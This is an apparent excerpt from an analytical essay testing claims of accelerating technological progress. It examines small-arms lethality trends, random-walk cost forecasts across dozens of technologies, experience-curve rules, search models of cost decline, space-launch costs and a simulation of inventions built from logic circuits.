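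The rate-of-fire figures for modern weapons have a similar problem. Lawrence (2019), in *Data Used for the ARL Paper*, points out that they are cyclic rates, which measure how fast the mechanism can fire rather than how fast a soldier can keep firing. If the M27's sustained rate were 70 shots a minute instead of 700, its score would fall by a factor of 2.5. This would weaken the late acceleration but not remove it.

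### Forecasting from 1800 and 1900

The hindcasts are a stronger defence, because Kott and colleagues fitted the weights only to weapons that a forecaster could have known about at the time. They first used data available in 1800 and measured the errors for 1800–1900 and 1800–2015. They then refitted the weights to data available in 1900 and measured the errors for 1900–2015. The percentages in the table are averages of these three results.

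If the weights had merely matched accidents in the early data, later weapons should have strayed far from the curve. With errors of 11%, they appear not to have. But the percentages almost certainly refer to the logarithm of the score, since the scores themselves miss even the fitted curve by far more than 11%. At a log score of 5, an 11% error means the score is off by a factor of about 3.5. The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. Kott and colleagues set the log score to 1 in the year 1200. If they had set it to 11, the same miss would have been an error of less than 4%.

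The single average also doesn't show whether the forecasts from 1800 were consistently too low, as one would expect if progress really changed pace in the 1830s. It counts the nineteenth century twice, by itself and as part of 1800–2015.

The comparison is also unfair to the piecewise curve as a description of history. A forecaster in 1800 could not have known about a break in 1832 and had no later weapons from which to estimate the second slope, so in two of the three hindcasts the piecewise curve could do no better than the plain exponential. Because breaks come without warning, the curve is less useful for forecasting, but this is not evidence that the break did not happen. The hindcasts also do not help to choose between smooth curves, since the quadratic and the double exponential differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

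They also cannot show that the score measures progress. The weights fitted to the early data define the quantity the forecaster then predicts. A good result means that the old relation between date and attributes persisted, even if a soldier would have ranked the weapons differently.

Every weapon after 1991 falls below the quadratic curve, because in that year the curve reached 6.18, the highest log score in the data. By 2018 the curve had risen to 6.53, which in unlogged terms is more than twice the highest score of any weapon. This fits the observation in The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) that infantry weapons had stopped firing faster by about the mid-twentieth century.

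Kott and colleagues forecast a log score of 6.97 for 2050, a rise of 0.80. They do not mention that almost half of this rise would only close the existing gap. They judged the forecast feasible because known research might add 0.78: 0.08 from faster bullets, 0.16 from heavier ones and 0.54 from computerized aiming that extends range by 70%. But they had estimated that range could increase by 50% to 100%, which gives a total between 0.65 and 0.95.

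### Frozen weights and shuffled dates

A fairer test would fix the weights before looking at the trend. The weights could be fitted to weapons from before 1600, then used unchanged to score all later weapons. The five curves could then be validly compared by BIC, since all would be fitted to the same scores. The early weapons provide little information about rate of fire, which ranges only from 0.5 to 5 shots a minute among the examples, so a failure might just reflect thin data. The test should therefore also be run in reverse, using weights fitted to the later weapons to score the earlier ones. If growth speeds up over the full record under both sets of weights, the acceleration does not depend on the choice of weights.

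Another check comes from genetics, where researchers use samples of different ages to estimate how fast viruses and bacteria evolve. *The Evolution of Molecular Clocks* describes how they shuffle the dates among the samples at random and estimate the rate again. If the real dates give a result clearly outside the shuffled range, the data contain information about time. For small arms, one would keep each weapon's four attributes together, reassign the 120 dates at random, refit the weights and the curve, and record R². After a thousand repetitions, the share of shuffles with an R² of at least 0.955 would show how often the procedure finds such a fit when there is no trend.

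The small-arms score would almost certainly pass. An ordinary regression on 120 weapons, using four attributes unrelated to their dates, gives an average R² of about 0.03. Passing would show only that weapons changed over time, which is already known.

Shuffling single weapons also ignores the fact that weapons in the same family, such as muskets, resemble each other and come from the same few centuries. Geneticists have the same problem when closely related samples share a date, and *The effect of genetic structure on molecular dating* describes shuffling whole clusters as a remedy. The seven families in the small-arms data, from bows to assault rifles, can be arranged in 5,040 orders. If many of the wrong orders fit well, that would suggest the procedure can make almost any history look regular.

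The hardest test would replace the real attributes with four simulated random walks with drift, which are easy to mistake for a steady trend. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that even a random walk without drift gives an R² of about 0.44 when regressed on time, however long the series. Combining several walks makes a close fit easier still. *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions* (Phillips, 1998) showed mathematically that combinations of random walks can approximate continuous curves. Four attributes are few to combine, but *Toward universal laws of technology evolution* (Kott, 2020) extended the method to weapons from bows to tanks, using a score that combines six.

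If simulated weapons often fitted a curve as closely as the real ones did, and an accelerating curve also fitted them best, the eight-century trend could be explained without a law. Kott has published the full dataset, so anyone could run the test.

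## Fifty technologies treated as random walks

A random walk with drift, the hardest test for the small-arms trend, can also be used to forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled the costs of 53 technologies this way and checked the model by making thousands of forecasts from past dates.

They begin with three sources of energy. Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. American nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. Solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A sceptic could ask why coal shouldn't become much cheaper over the next twenty years, or solar power more expensive.

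Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers took whatever cost records they could find in published work. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 series and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals. The rest include transistors, hard disks, wind turbines, televisions, milk, beer and DNA sequencing. Many of the series are only 15 or 20 years long.

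### Shocks that do not fade

The model is

ln c(t) = ln c(t − 1) − μ + n(t)

Here c is the cost of one unit, μ is the average yearly improvement and n is a chance shock with standard deviation K. For solar panels, μ is 0.10 and K is 0.15. If a shortage makes panels 15% more expensive one year, later prices in the model fall on average at the usual rate from that higher level. In the curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted to information technology in 2011, the price would instead drift back to the old trend.

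To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and extend that average from the latest cost. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term grows because new shocks keep accumulating. The second comes from misjudging μ, and with a small m it soon dominates.

The real shocks were not independent, since a good year tended to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock v carry over into the next:

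n(t) = v(t) + θ · v(t − 1)

A θ of 0.63 best matched the forecast errors and implies a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring years. The table applies their formulas to a technology as volatile as solar panels. An entry of 2 means the actual cost is typically twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks, m = 5 | Correlated shocks, m = 5 | Correlated shocks, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
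| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

At solar's average rate of improvement, cost falls by a factor of 7.4 in twenty years. A forecast based on only five yearly changes is typically off by a factor almost as large. Even using all 33 yearly changes available in 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030.

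### What pooling adds

A single series can hardly test these formulas. The solar price data cover only 34 years, too few for two 20-year forecasts that don't overlap, and one forecast error is not enough to estimate the typical size of errors.

Farmer and Lafond avoided this problem by assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random walk, each with its own μ and K. They divided each forecast error by the size the model predicts for that technology and horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors for beer one year ahead and for transistors fifteen years ahead should have the same distribution, so errors from all the technologies can be pooled in one test.

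With m = 5, the data allow 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 extend no more than 20 years ahead. Many of these overlap, so they contain far less information than 6,391 independent forecasts would. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets with the same lengths, drifts and shock sizes, and repeated the analysis on each. Longer series also carry more weight because they yield more forecasts. The 79-year record of American milk prices supplies about a fifth of the 6,391, although weighting the technologies equally did not change the results much.

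The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. The model understated the squared errors by a factor of about two when it assumed independent shocks, but the distribution of errors passed the test with θ = 0.63.

When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only 0.27, but matching the forecast errors required 0.63. Averaging prices over each calendar year is enough to produce a θ of about 0.27 in a pure random walk, so the individual series give little sign of anything beyond this effect. The forecast errors may have required a higher value because the underlying pace of progress in some technologies changed, which also enlarges errors. Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain several clear breaks in trend, which they did not model separately.

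Forecasts improved as more past data were used (as m rose from 4 to 16), by roughly the amount expected if each technology improves at a constant pace. If the pace had been changing quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. In the long-range forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted, whereas general acceleration would have made it faster. This bias was statistically detectable only beyond 11 years, where few technologies have data.

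The hindcasts could still have missed a mild acceleration. In Kurzweil's formula for computing, the growth rate doubles about every 57 years. If solar panel improvement sped up at that rate, a 20-year forecast would be too pessimistic by a factor of 1.4, much less than the typical error of a factor of 7.1. Only nine of the 53 series are long enough for a 20-year forecast.

In energy, the forecasting errors have gone the other way. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than every forecasting method predicted. Six related technologies over one period are too few to establish a general speed-up, but they are a reason not to read much into the slight slowness in the older data.

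### A doubling of pace that chance can produce

A random walk with constant drift produces fast and slow spells by chance, so it serves as the null hypothesis. Anyone who claims that a technology has sped up needs to show that such a walk would be unlikely to produce the same record.

Suppose that the log of a technology's cost falls by an average of 0.10 a year for five years, then by 0.20 a year for the next five. The pace appears to have doubled. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

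0.15 · √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.095

The difference of 0.10 is therefore about one standard error. If the underlying pace had not changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 29% of the time. For the same difference to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold, each average would have to cover about 18 years.

In general, detecting a doubling from μ to 2μ takes 8 · (K/μ)² years of data on each side of the change. The table shows this number for six technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates.

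| Technology | Years of data | μ | K | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 6 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 10 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 18 |
| Magnesium | 40 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 40 |

A lasting doubling in the pace of improvement would have been noticeable within a few years for transistors, but for magnesium even a 40-year record, split in the middle to compare the two halves, is too short to show such a change.

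These figures are minimums because they assume independent shocks. If good years come in runs, five years of data provide less independent evidence. With θ = 0.63, the standard error in the solar example rises from 0.095 to 0.12, and the years needed on each side rise from 18 to about 34.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the dividing date before looking at the data. An analyst who compares ten separate pairs of periods has a 37% chance of finding at least one gap of two standard errors even if nothing has changed. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of a record for the best breakpoint, the appropriate threshold is about three standard errors instead of two. The solar example would then need about 40 years of data on each side of the dividing date if shocks are independent and 76 if they are correlated, and none of the 53 series is that long.

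Some breaks in trend remain significant under the random-walk model. Nordhaus found that the yearly improvement in computing rose from about 0.03 to 0.45 in the 1940s, with roughly forty years of twentieth-century data before the break and sixty years of data after it. Even if K is 0.4, higher than for memory chips, and shocks are correlated, the two rates differ by 3.7 standard errors. The random walk is a much bigger problem for claims based on five or ten recent years.

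Short periods also mislead in another way, as recent data on electronic components show. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they measured the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and tracked the highest such level to date. They counted a rise of at least 26% as a substantial advance. About 78% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

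A forecaster who extrapolated from that first year would expect far too much. But part of the pattern follows from the definitions. Every three-year period starts with a large gain, so the first year's share is bound to be high. If advances came at random in 22% of years, 78% of the episodes would also last one year. The figures are compatible with advances arriving at random, which is another reason not to treat one jump as a change of pace.

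### Time or production

The random walk describes progress as a function of time, as if costs would fall whatever anyone did. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared that view with rules based on production. They used 62 technologies with between 10 and 39 years of data on both cost and output, and hindcast each with six rules:

- cost falls exponentially with time (a generalized Moore's law)
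- cost depends on cumulative production (Wright's law)
- cost depends on cumulative production a year earlier
- cost depends on annual production, through economies of scale
- cost depends on both annual and cumulative production
- cost depends on both time and cumulative production

The last rule fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law slightly behind at long horizons. The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule.

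The hindcasts also gave Wright's law an advantage by using actual production figures for the years being predicted. A real forecaster would have to forecast production before forecasting cost.

Wright's law and Moore's law performed almost equally well because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and under that condition the two rules coincide. If the growth of solar production suddenly sped up, for example, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict the same rate of decline as before. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between the two.

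In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues met the same obstacle with 51 products. They related yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in experience, whereas most earlier studies had related the levels. In about half of the series, the older method showed a standard warning sign of a spurious regression, in which two quantities appear connected only because both are trending. With the new method, the two rules again performed about equally well. Lafond and colleagues showed mathematically that Wright's law would have a clear advantage only if production growth fluctuated a great deal, and in most of their data it was smooth.

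So these studies cannot show whether costs fall with time or with effort. Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues (2025) report in *Technological progress at national level* that countries are adopting technologies at increasing speeds. Under Wright's law, faster adoption could make costs fall faster, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

### Different rates for different technologies

Costs in Farmer and Lafond's data fell at rates from 1% a year for carbon black, a pigment, to more than 50% for DNA sequencing. Magee's group found a similar spread in rates of performance improvement, with a roughly constant rate within each field. Its later study, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated rates for 1,757 fields that together cover the American patent system. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to more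 than 200% for managing computer networks. The think tank ITIF (2020) notes that more than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, so their performance takes over five years to double.

Researchers had measured performance directly in only 30 fields. They estimated the other rates from patents, and each estimate is a single average for 1976–2015, so it cannot show whether the pace changed within a field. The evidence that rates differ between fields is much stronger than the evidence that each field's rate stays constant.

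A universal law does not easily explain this variety. If technology speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next, costs should also have fallen quickly for aluminium and household appliances, whose makers had those tools too. They fell by only about 2% a year. A defender of the law would have to explain why the feedback is strong in some fields and nearly absent in others, or restrict the law to information technology.

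Kurzweil has a better answer, because he attributes the acceleration to new techniques replacing old ones. Nagy and colleagues included a series in their database only if its unit kept the same function, and most series cover one product for a few decades. Such data can show steady progress within each technique but miss faster progress across successive techniques. Farmer and Lafond themselves suggest that a constant rate may be a good approximation only for periods of up to about 50 years.

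When technologies improve at different constant rates, their total performance can appear to accelerate, as a record series can. If two technologies start with equal performance and one improves by 3% a year and the other by 30%, both compounded continuously, their combined performance at first grows at 16.5% a year. After ten years it grows at 28% a year, because the faster technology now makes up most of the total.

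Measured by cost, the same pair appears to slow down. If a buyer spends equally on both at first and keeps buying the same quantities, the total cost falls 16.5% a year at the start but only 4.7% a year after ten years, because most of the remaining cost is for the technology that improves more slowly. Neither technology has changed pace, so a claim that "technology as a whole" is speeding up or slowing down depends partly on how the technologies are combined.

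### Technologies missing from the databases

The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize, sugar and nuclear electricity. Dropping them was reasonable because the study was about improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond used the whole of each record to decide which ones qualified. A forecaster with six years of data could not have known this. The hindcasts therefore show how predictable technologies are if they turn out to improve. Farmer and Lafond found that randomly removing half of the remaining 53 series made little difference, but that doesn't show what adding the 13 back would do.

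The main source of the chemical data was a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so forecasts based on it were not tested against the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the raw materials for many of those chemicals. The chemicals also share raw materials, and their data cover much of the same period, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated technologies would.

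A more basic gap is the absence of technologies that nobody kept records of. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, so a product abandoned after four years because its cost wasn't falling could not qualify. The average rate of improvement in such a database is therefore probably too high for technologies in general. The effect on acceleration is harder to judge, because leaving out failures would make progress look faster and steadier but would not necessarily make it appear to accelerate.

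Selection is easier to trace in a newer dataset on adoption. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) found that 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, spread along S-curves of very similar shape. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), explains how the 120 were selected from 1,362 series. Of these, 958 had at least ten observations, and only 457 of those covered most of an S-curve, including a rise past 80% of the estimated ceiling. Choosing one series per technology left 155, and removing unsuitable or closely correlated series left 120.

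The similarity therefore holds among technologies whose growth had already levelled off. Wagenvoort removed some series by judgement at the last stage, and restoring most of them changed the forecasts little. But that check still omits the hundreds of series excluded earlier for not completing a curve.

The thesis also shows how easily a computer can misclassify noise as a change of trend. A program searched for the date at which each technology began to decline and identified a date in 306 of the series. Wagenvoort inspected all 306 and overrode the program in 85. In 80 of those cases, it had classified ordinary fluctuations near the ceiling as the start of a lasting decline.

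## Searching for better components

Farmer and Lafond's random walk describes how costs move from year to year but does not explain why they fall. One explanation is trial and error. If engineers try designs at random and keep only the cheaper ones, costs fall along a regular curve, even if no design makes the next one easier to find.

### One component

Suppose a product has a single component, and each new design for it has a cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After m trials, the m costs divide the range into m + 1 gaps of equal average length. The cheapest design lies at the end of the first gap, so its expected cost is

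1/(m + 1)

The lowest cost found averages 0.1 after 9 trials, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999. To halve the cost, engineers must roughly double the total number of trials. A design that beats the current best costs half as much on average, but the chance of finding one falls in proportion to the current best cost. The first thousand trials produce about seven improvements, and the first million produce only about 14.

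The economist John Muth used this idea to explain Wright's law. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) describes random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. The theory accounts for the long-run trend, a slow start, irregular improvements and an eventual end to cost reduction. Muth complained that earlier theorists had either failed to match the facts or assumed what they wanted to explain.

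In a single search, the cost stays flat for long stretches between drops, and it typically differs from its expected value by about 100%. In a product with 100 independent components, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the total cost typically differs from its expected value by only about 10%.

### Components that affect each other

In most products, a change to one part also affects others. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (1998), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, simulated a factory's search for better "recipes", or complete descriptions of how to make a product. Their simulated cost curves matched real ones, but only for suitably chosen parameters. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified the recipe model enough to work out the shape of the curve mathematically. Their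 search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the other components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw new random costs for the whole cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise keep all the old ones.

Let d be the number of components in a cluster and C their total cost. Two random costs between 0 and 1 add up to less than C with probability C²/2 (for C below 1), which is the area of a triangle. For three costs the probability is C³/6, the volume of a pyramid. In general, the chance of success is proportional to C^d. Each success lowers the total by an amount that is itself proportional to C on average, so

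dC/dm = −K · C^(d+1)

where K is a constant. After many trials the solution approaches

C ∝ m^(−1/d)

This is a power law, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Costs fall more slowly in larger clusters because a trial succeeds only if the new costs are low in total, which becomes much less likely as more of them have to be low at once.

| Components that change together (d) | Fall in cost per doubling of trials | Increase in total trials needed to halve the cost |
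|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 32-fold |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024-fold |

McNerney and colleagues also allow components to differ in difficulty, which they call γ. It is 1, as in the table, if halving the target cost halves the chance of reaching it, and 2 if halving the target cost cuts the chance to a quarter. The exponent is then −1/(γd). The number of components in the product does not affect the exponent, although a product with more components improves slowly for longer at the start.

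They checked the formula by simulating products of 10 and 30 components, with d equal to 1 or 4. Costs fell along the predicted slope but were slightly lower than predicted. For large d, the slow start was more pronounced than the formula predicted.

### Bottlenecks

In real designs, components differ in how many others they affect. A component improves mainly through the smallest cluster it belongs to, since trials on small clusters succeed most often. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly, and in time it makes up most of the total cost. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that cluster the design complexity, and it replaces d in the exponent.

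The study simulated three designs with seven components, 50,000 times each. In the first, four components tied for slowest to improve, the random variation among them averaged out, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In the second, one component improved much more slowly than the rest, so the total cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply when that component improved. Anyone who saw just one of these histories could mistake a drop for a technological revolution, though the search rule never changed.

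One component that improves slowly can hold back the whole product because costs add up. But when performance is several factors multiplied together, a 10% gain in any of them raises the whole by 10%. Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, gives an example from the Tevatron, a particle collider in Illinois. Its luminosity, which determines how many collisions of interest occur per second, depends on the number of protons, the number of antiprotons and how tightly the beams are squeezed. Between 2001 and 2011, about 30 improvements averaging 14% each raised luminosity 50-fold.

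The Tevatron also bears on a weak assumption in the model, that each new design is unrelated to the current one. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a competent designer should do better. If each trial instead changed the current cost by a random percentage, the chance of success would stay the same, and constant effort would bring exponential progress. The Tevatron's record looked like that from 2002 to 2007, when its luminosity doubled about every 1.4 years, but the doubling time then lengthened to about six years. Shiltsev reports that progress at colliders usually slows like this once their staff have explored the available ideas. He attributes the exponential phase to teams setting their goals as percentage gains, but this doesn't explain why the gains arrived at regular intervals.

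### Comparison with real technologies

McNerney and colleagues plot cost histories for coal power plants, ethanol, solar panels and transistors, and fit a power law to each. They stretched and shifted the four series to give them similar slopes, so the chart supports the general power-law shape but can't be used to test the predicted exponent. They did not measure the design complexity of any of the four technologies.

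Costs typically fall by about 20% per doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to γd = 3. That could mean three interacting components of ordinary difficulty or one very difficult component, and γ is hard to measure separately. When the study appeared in a journal in 2011, co-author Jessika Trancik told MIT News that the team would next test the theory on many technologies.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, carried out the first such test, on 27 fields of technology. Engineers' charts of which parts affect which were too scarce, so the researchers counted six words or word stems, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", in about 100 of the most-cited patents in each field. They had found that inventors often use these words to describe parts or requirements that interfere with each other. Fields with fewer such words tended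 to improve faster. The correlation between the yearly rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002).

A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. The word count is also a crude measure, because mechanical engineers may write more about failure for reasons unrelated to how their parts interact. The researchers checked what the words meant by reading 60 patents from only five fields.

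However, there is a good engineering reason to expect the result. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that carry a lot of power. Chips handle signals at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts from each other. In a powerful machine, designers have to match connected parts closely and deal with side effects such as heat. This difference would help explain why chips improve so much faster than household appliances.

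### From trials to years

The search rule relates cost to the number of trials. To get a curve over time, one also needs to know how many trials people make each year. If M is the cumulative number of trials and α = 1/(γd), then

cost ∝ M^(−α)

and the yearly percentage fall in cost is α times the yearly percentage growth in M, measured in logarithms.

The table shows one search rule, with α = 1/3, under three patterns of effort. Cost starts at 100. In every row, cumulative trials initially grow at a rate that would double them in five years. In the last row, that growth rate doubles every 20 years.

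| Effort | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of trials every year | 100 | 75 | 64 | 58 | 53 |
| Cumulative trials grow exponentially | 100 | 63 | 40 | 25 | 16 |
| Cumulative trials grow at a rising rate | 100 | 58 | 26 | 8.7 | 1.8 |

With constant effort, cost falls 25% in the first decade and 8% in the fourth. With exponential growth in cumulative trials, it falls 37% every decade. In the last row, it falls 42% in the first decade and 79% in the fourth. Progress accelerates in that case even though each halving of cost still takes eight times as many total trials. If the number of trials per year rose by a fixed amount each year, cumulative trials would grow roughly as the square of time, which is too slow even for steady progress.

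The same rule can be written for performance, A = 1/cost, with L trials a year:

dA/dt = K · L · A^(1−γd)

This is Jones's growth equation with λ = 1 and β = γd. Jones included β to represent ideas getting harder to find, while in the search model it follows from trial and error. In Kurzweil's equations, a larger budget is enough to raise the growth rate of technology, but in the search model the budget has to grow faster.

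Random search in a fixed population cannot give a negative β, the kind of feedback that would speed up progress without extra effort, but the population can change. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976), applied researchers search a given range of possibilities, and basic research shifts that range. With constant amounts of both kinds of research, technology advances at the pace of basic knowledge instead of slowing down. New inventions could also enlarge the population by supplying parts for further combinations.

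### Plotting progress against effort

Nobody counts trials, so researchers generally use cumulative production as a stand-in. Sahal's equivalence between time and production is then an obstacle. If cost falls exponentially at rate a and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/g)

Nagy and colleagues calculated a/g for their 62 technologies and found that it closely matched the exponent from fitting Wright's law directly. The match follows from the two exponential trends, so it does not show whether production lowered costs.

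Uneven production helps less than one might hope, because cumulative output smooths out the fluctuations. If annual output grows by an average of 10% a year, with random deviations of 20 percentage points, a formula from Lafond and colleagues gives deviations of only about 4.5 points in the growth of cumulative output.

A useful test is to plot progress against cumulative effort as well as time. With logarithmic scales on both axes, search in a fixed population should give a straight line against effort after a slow start, however effort varied over the years. If progress accelerates over time but the effort curve is straight, growing effort can account for the acceleration. If the effort curve also steepens, each trial has become more productive. The cause might be better tools, as Kurzweil would expect, but it might also be a simpler design or new possibilities opened up by basic science.

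Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on 4,405 space launches since 1960. The average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,900 in 2024 dollars, or by 21% per doubling of cumulative payload. A straight line accounted for 79% of the variation when they plotted cost against cumulative payload and 74% when they plotted it against time. This gap is too small to settle which of the two better predicts cost.

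Launch costs have fallen faster recently partly because payload has grown faster, by 31% a year since 2020 compared with 4% a year in 2000–2019. But the effort curve also steepened. Cost fell 17% per doubling of payload during the Cold War and 44% afterwards, and a statistical test found a break in 2010, the year SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket first flew.

Most of that change did not come from better learning about particular rockets. Within a family of rockets, cost fell only about 6% per doubling of the family's payload, or 8% per doubling since the Cold War. Since 1995, the shift of payload to cheaper rockets has lowered costs more than improvement within families has. Payload is also a poor measure of search. The Falcon 9's engineers made many of their trials before it carried anything, and the cost data exclude spending on development.

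### When effort responds to progress

The main weakness of the test is that progress may increase effort. Cheaper launches, for instance, attract more payload. A straight line on a plot of progress against effort could therefore mean that effort drives progress, progress drives effort, or both.

Nordhaus described this problem with two equations in 2014. Let f be the yearly fall in cost and g the yearly growth of production:

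f = a + b · g

g = h + ε · f

Here a is the fall in cost that would happen without any experience, b is the effect of experience, h is growth in demand for reasons other than price, and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Suppose experience has no effect, so b = 0, while a and h are both 5% a year and ε is 1. Then cost falls 5% a year and production grows 10%. Someone who plots cost against cumulative production will find that cost falls 29% per doubling, and may wrongly credit this to experience.

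To break the loop, researchers need a period when something other than price determined production. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on needs at the front. Production rose quickly and later fell, so cumulative output did not follow a smooth exponential. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for instance, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943, four months after it began. Output then dropped sharply, but the labour hours per car kept falling.

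The researchers analysed hours of labour for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, unit costs for 523 military products, and price indices for branches of the War Department. A time trend accounted for 33%, 60% and 54% of the fall in cost in the three datasets, and experience accounted for roughly the rest. The result for the price indices is fragile, because the effect of experience disappears if the model gives each branch its own time trend.

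So production did lower costs, but it explained only about half of the fall. The other half is not evidence for a law of time, because it could include the effects of research in other industries, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product.

Defenders of a law of accelerating returns can accept all this, because the loop between progress and effort is what they propose. Nordhaus's equations show how strong it has to be. Solving them gives

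f = (a + b · h) / (1 − b · ε)

If b · ε is below 1, the loop speeds up progress, but the growth rate still settles at a constant. Progress keeps accelerating only if b · ε is at least 1. At exactly 1, cumulative production follows the same equation as knowledge in Kurzweil's first derivation of the double exponential, and above 1 it follows a hyperbola.

If cost falls by 20% per doubling, b is about 0.32, and production would have to rise by more than 3% for every 1% fall in cost. With the lower wartime estimates of b, between 0.06 and 0.22, it would have to rise by roughly 5% to 18%. But those estimates come mostly from mass production of fixed designs, and b could be higher for a series that spans several generations of a technology. Research budgets may also respond to progress more strongly than production does, but testing this would require figures on researchers and spending.

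## Combining existing inventions

Engineers who search within a single design draw on a limited set of possibilities, and better ones get harder to find. But if each invention can become a component of others, every success adds new possibilities. In 1912 engineers combined an existing vacuum tube, the triode, with other standard parts to build the amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates pure waves, and these circuits led to radio transmitters, receivers and broadcasting. Whether Kurzweil's law holds depends heavily on how strong this kind of feedback is.

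### Circuits built from circuits

The radio example comes from *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004), which appeared in a journal in 2006. Brian Arthur, an economist, and Wolfgang Polak simulated the process with logic circuits, whose inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s. They started with one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. They also gave the program a list of needs, such as comparing or adding two numbers.

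At each step the program picked up to 12 components at random, wired them together and tested the result. It kept any new circuit that met a need better than existing ones, or equally well at lower cost. That circuit became a component for later ones and replaced the circuit it had beaten wherever that was in use.

Within 250,000 steps, some runs produced a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers. When Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs down to those that help in building adders, the program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions of that size, so a program that wired up NAND gates at random would have had practically no chance of finding it.

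The program succeeded because it had simpler circuits to build on, such as the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of needs, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It kept only circuits that met a need, so without that need it discarded the parts it would have used later. The needs also had to be related. When the researchers asked for randomly chosen functions instead, the program often failed to build them.

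Recombination depends on demand for the intermediate products as well as on the supply of parts. Amplifiers had uses before broadcasting existed, and a component with no use of its own might never have lasted long enough to become part of something else. Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs in their simulation themselves, so it can't show how often intermediate products are useful in real economies.

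Inventions arrived in bursts. Once the program had a circuit for OR, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. Old circuits also disappeared in bursts. Suppose circuit A is used only inside circuit B. When a better version of B appears that doesn't contain A, A is no longer needed and drops out, along with any component that only A was using. Arthur and Polak compare these cascades to avalanches on a sandpile. Most were small and a few were large, roughly following a power law, though the networks were too small to establish this firmly.

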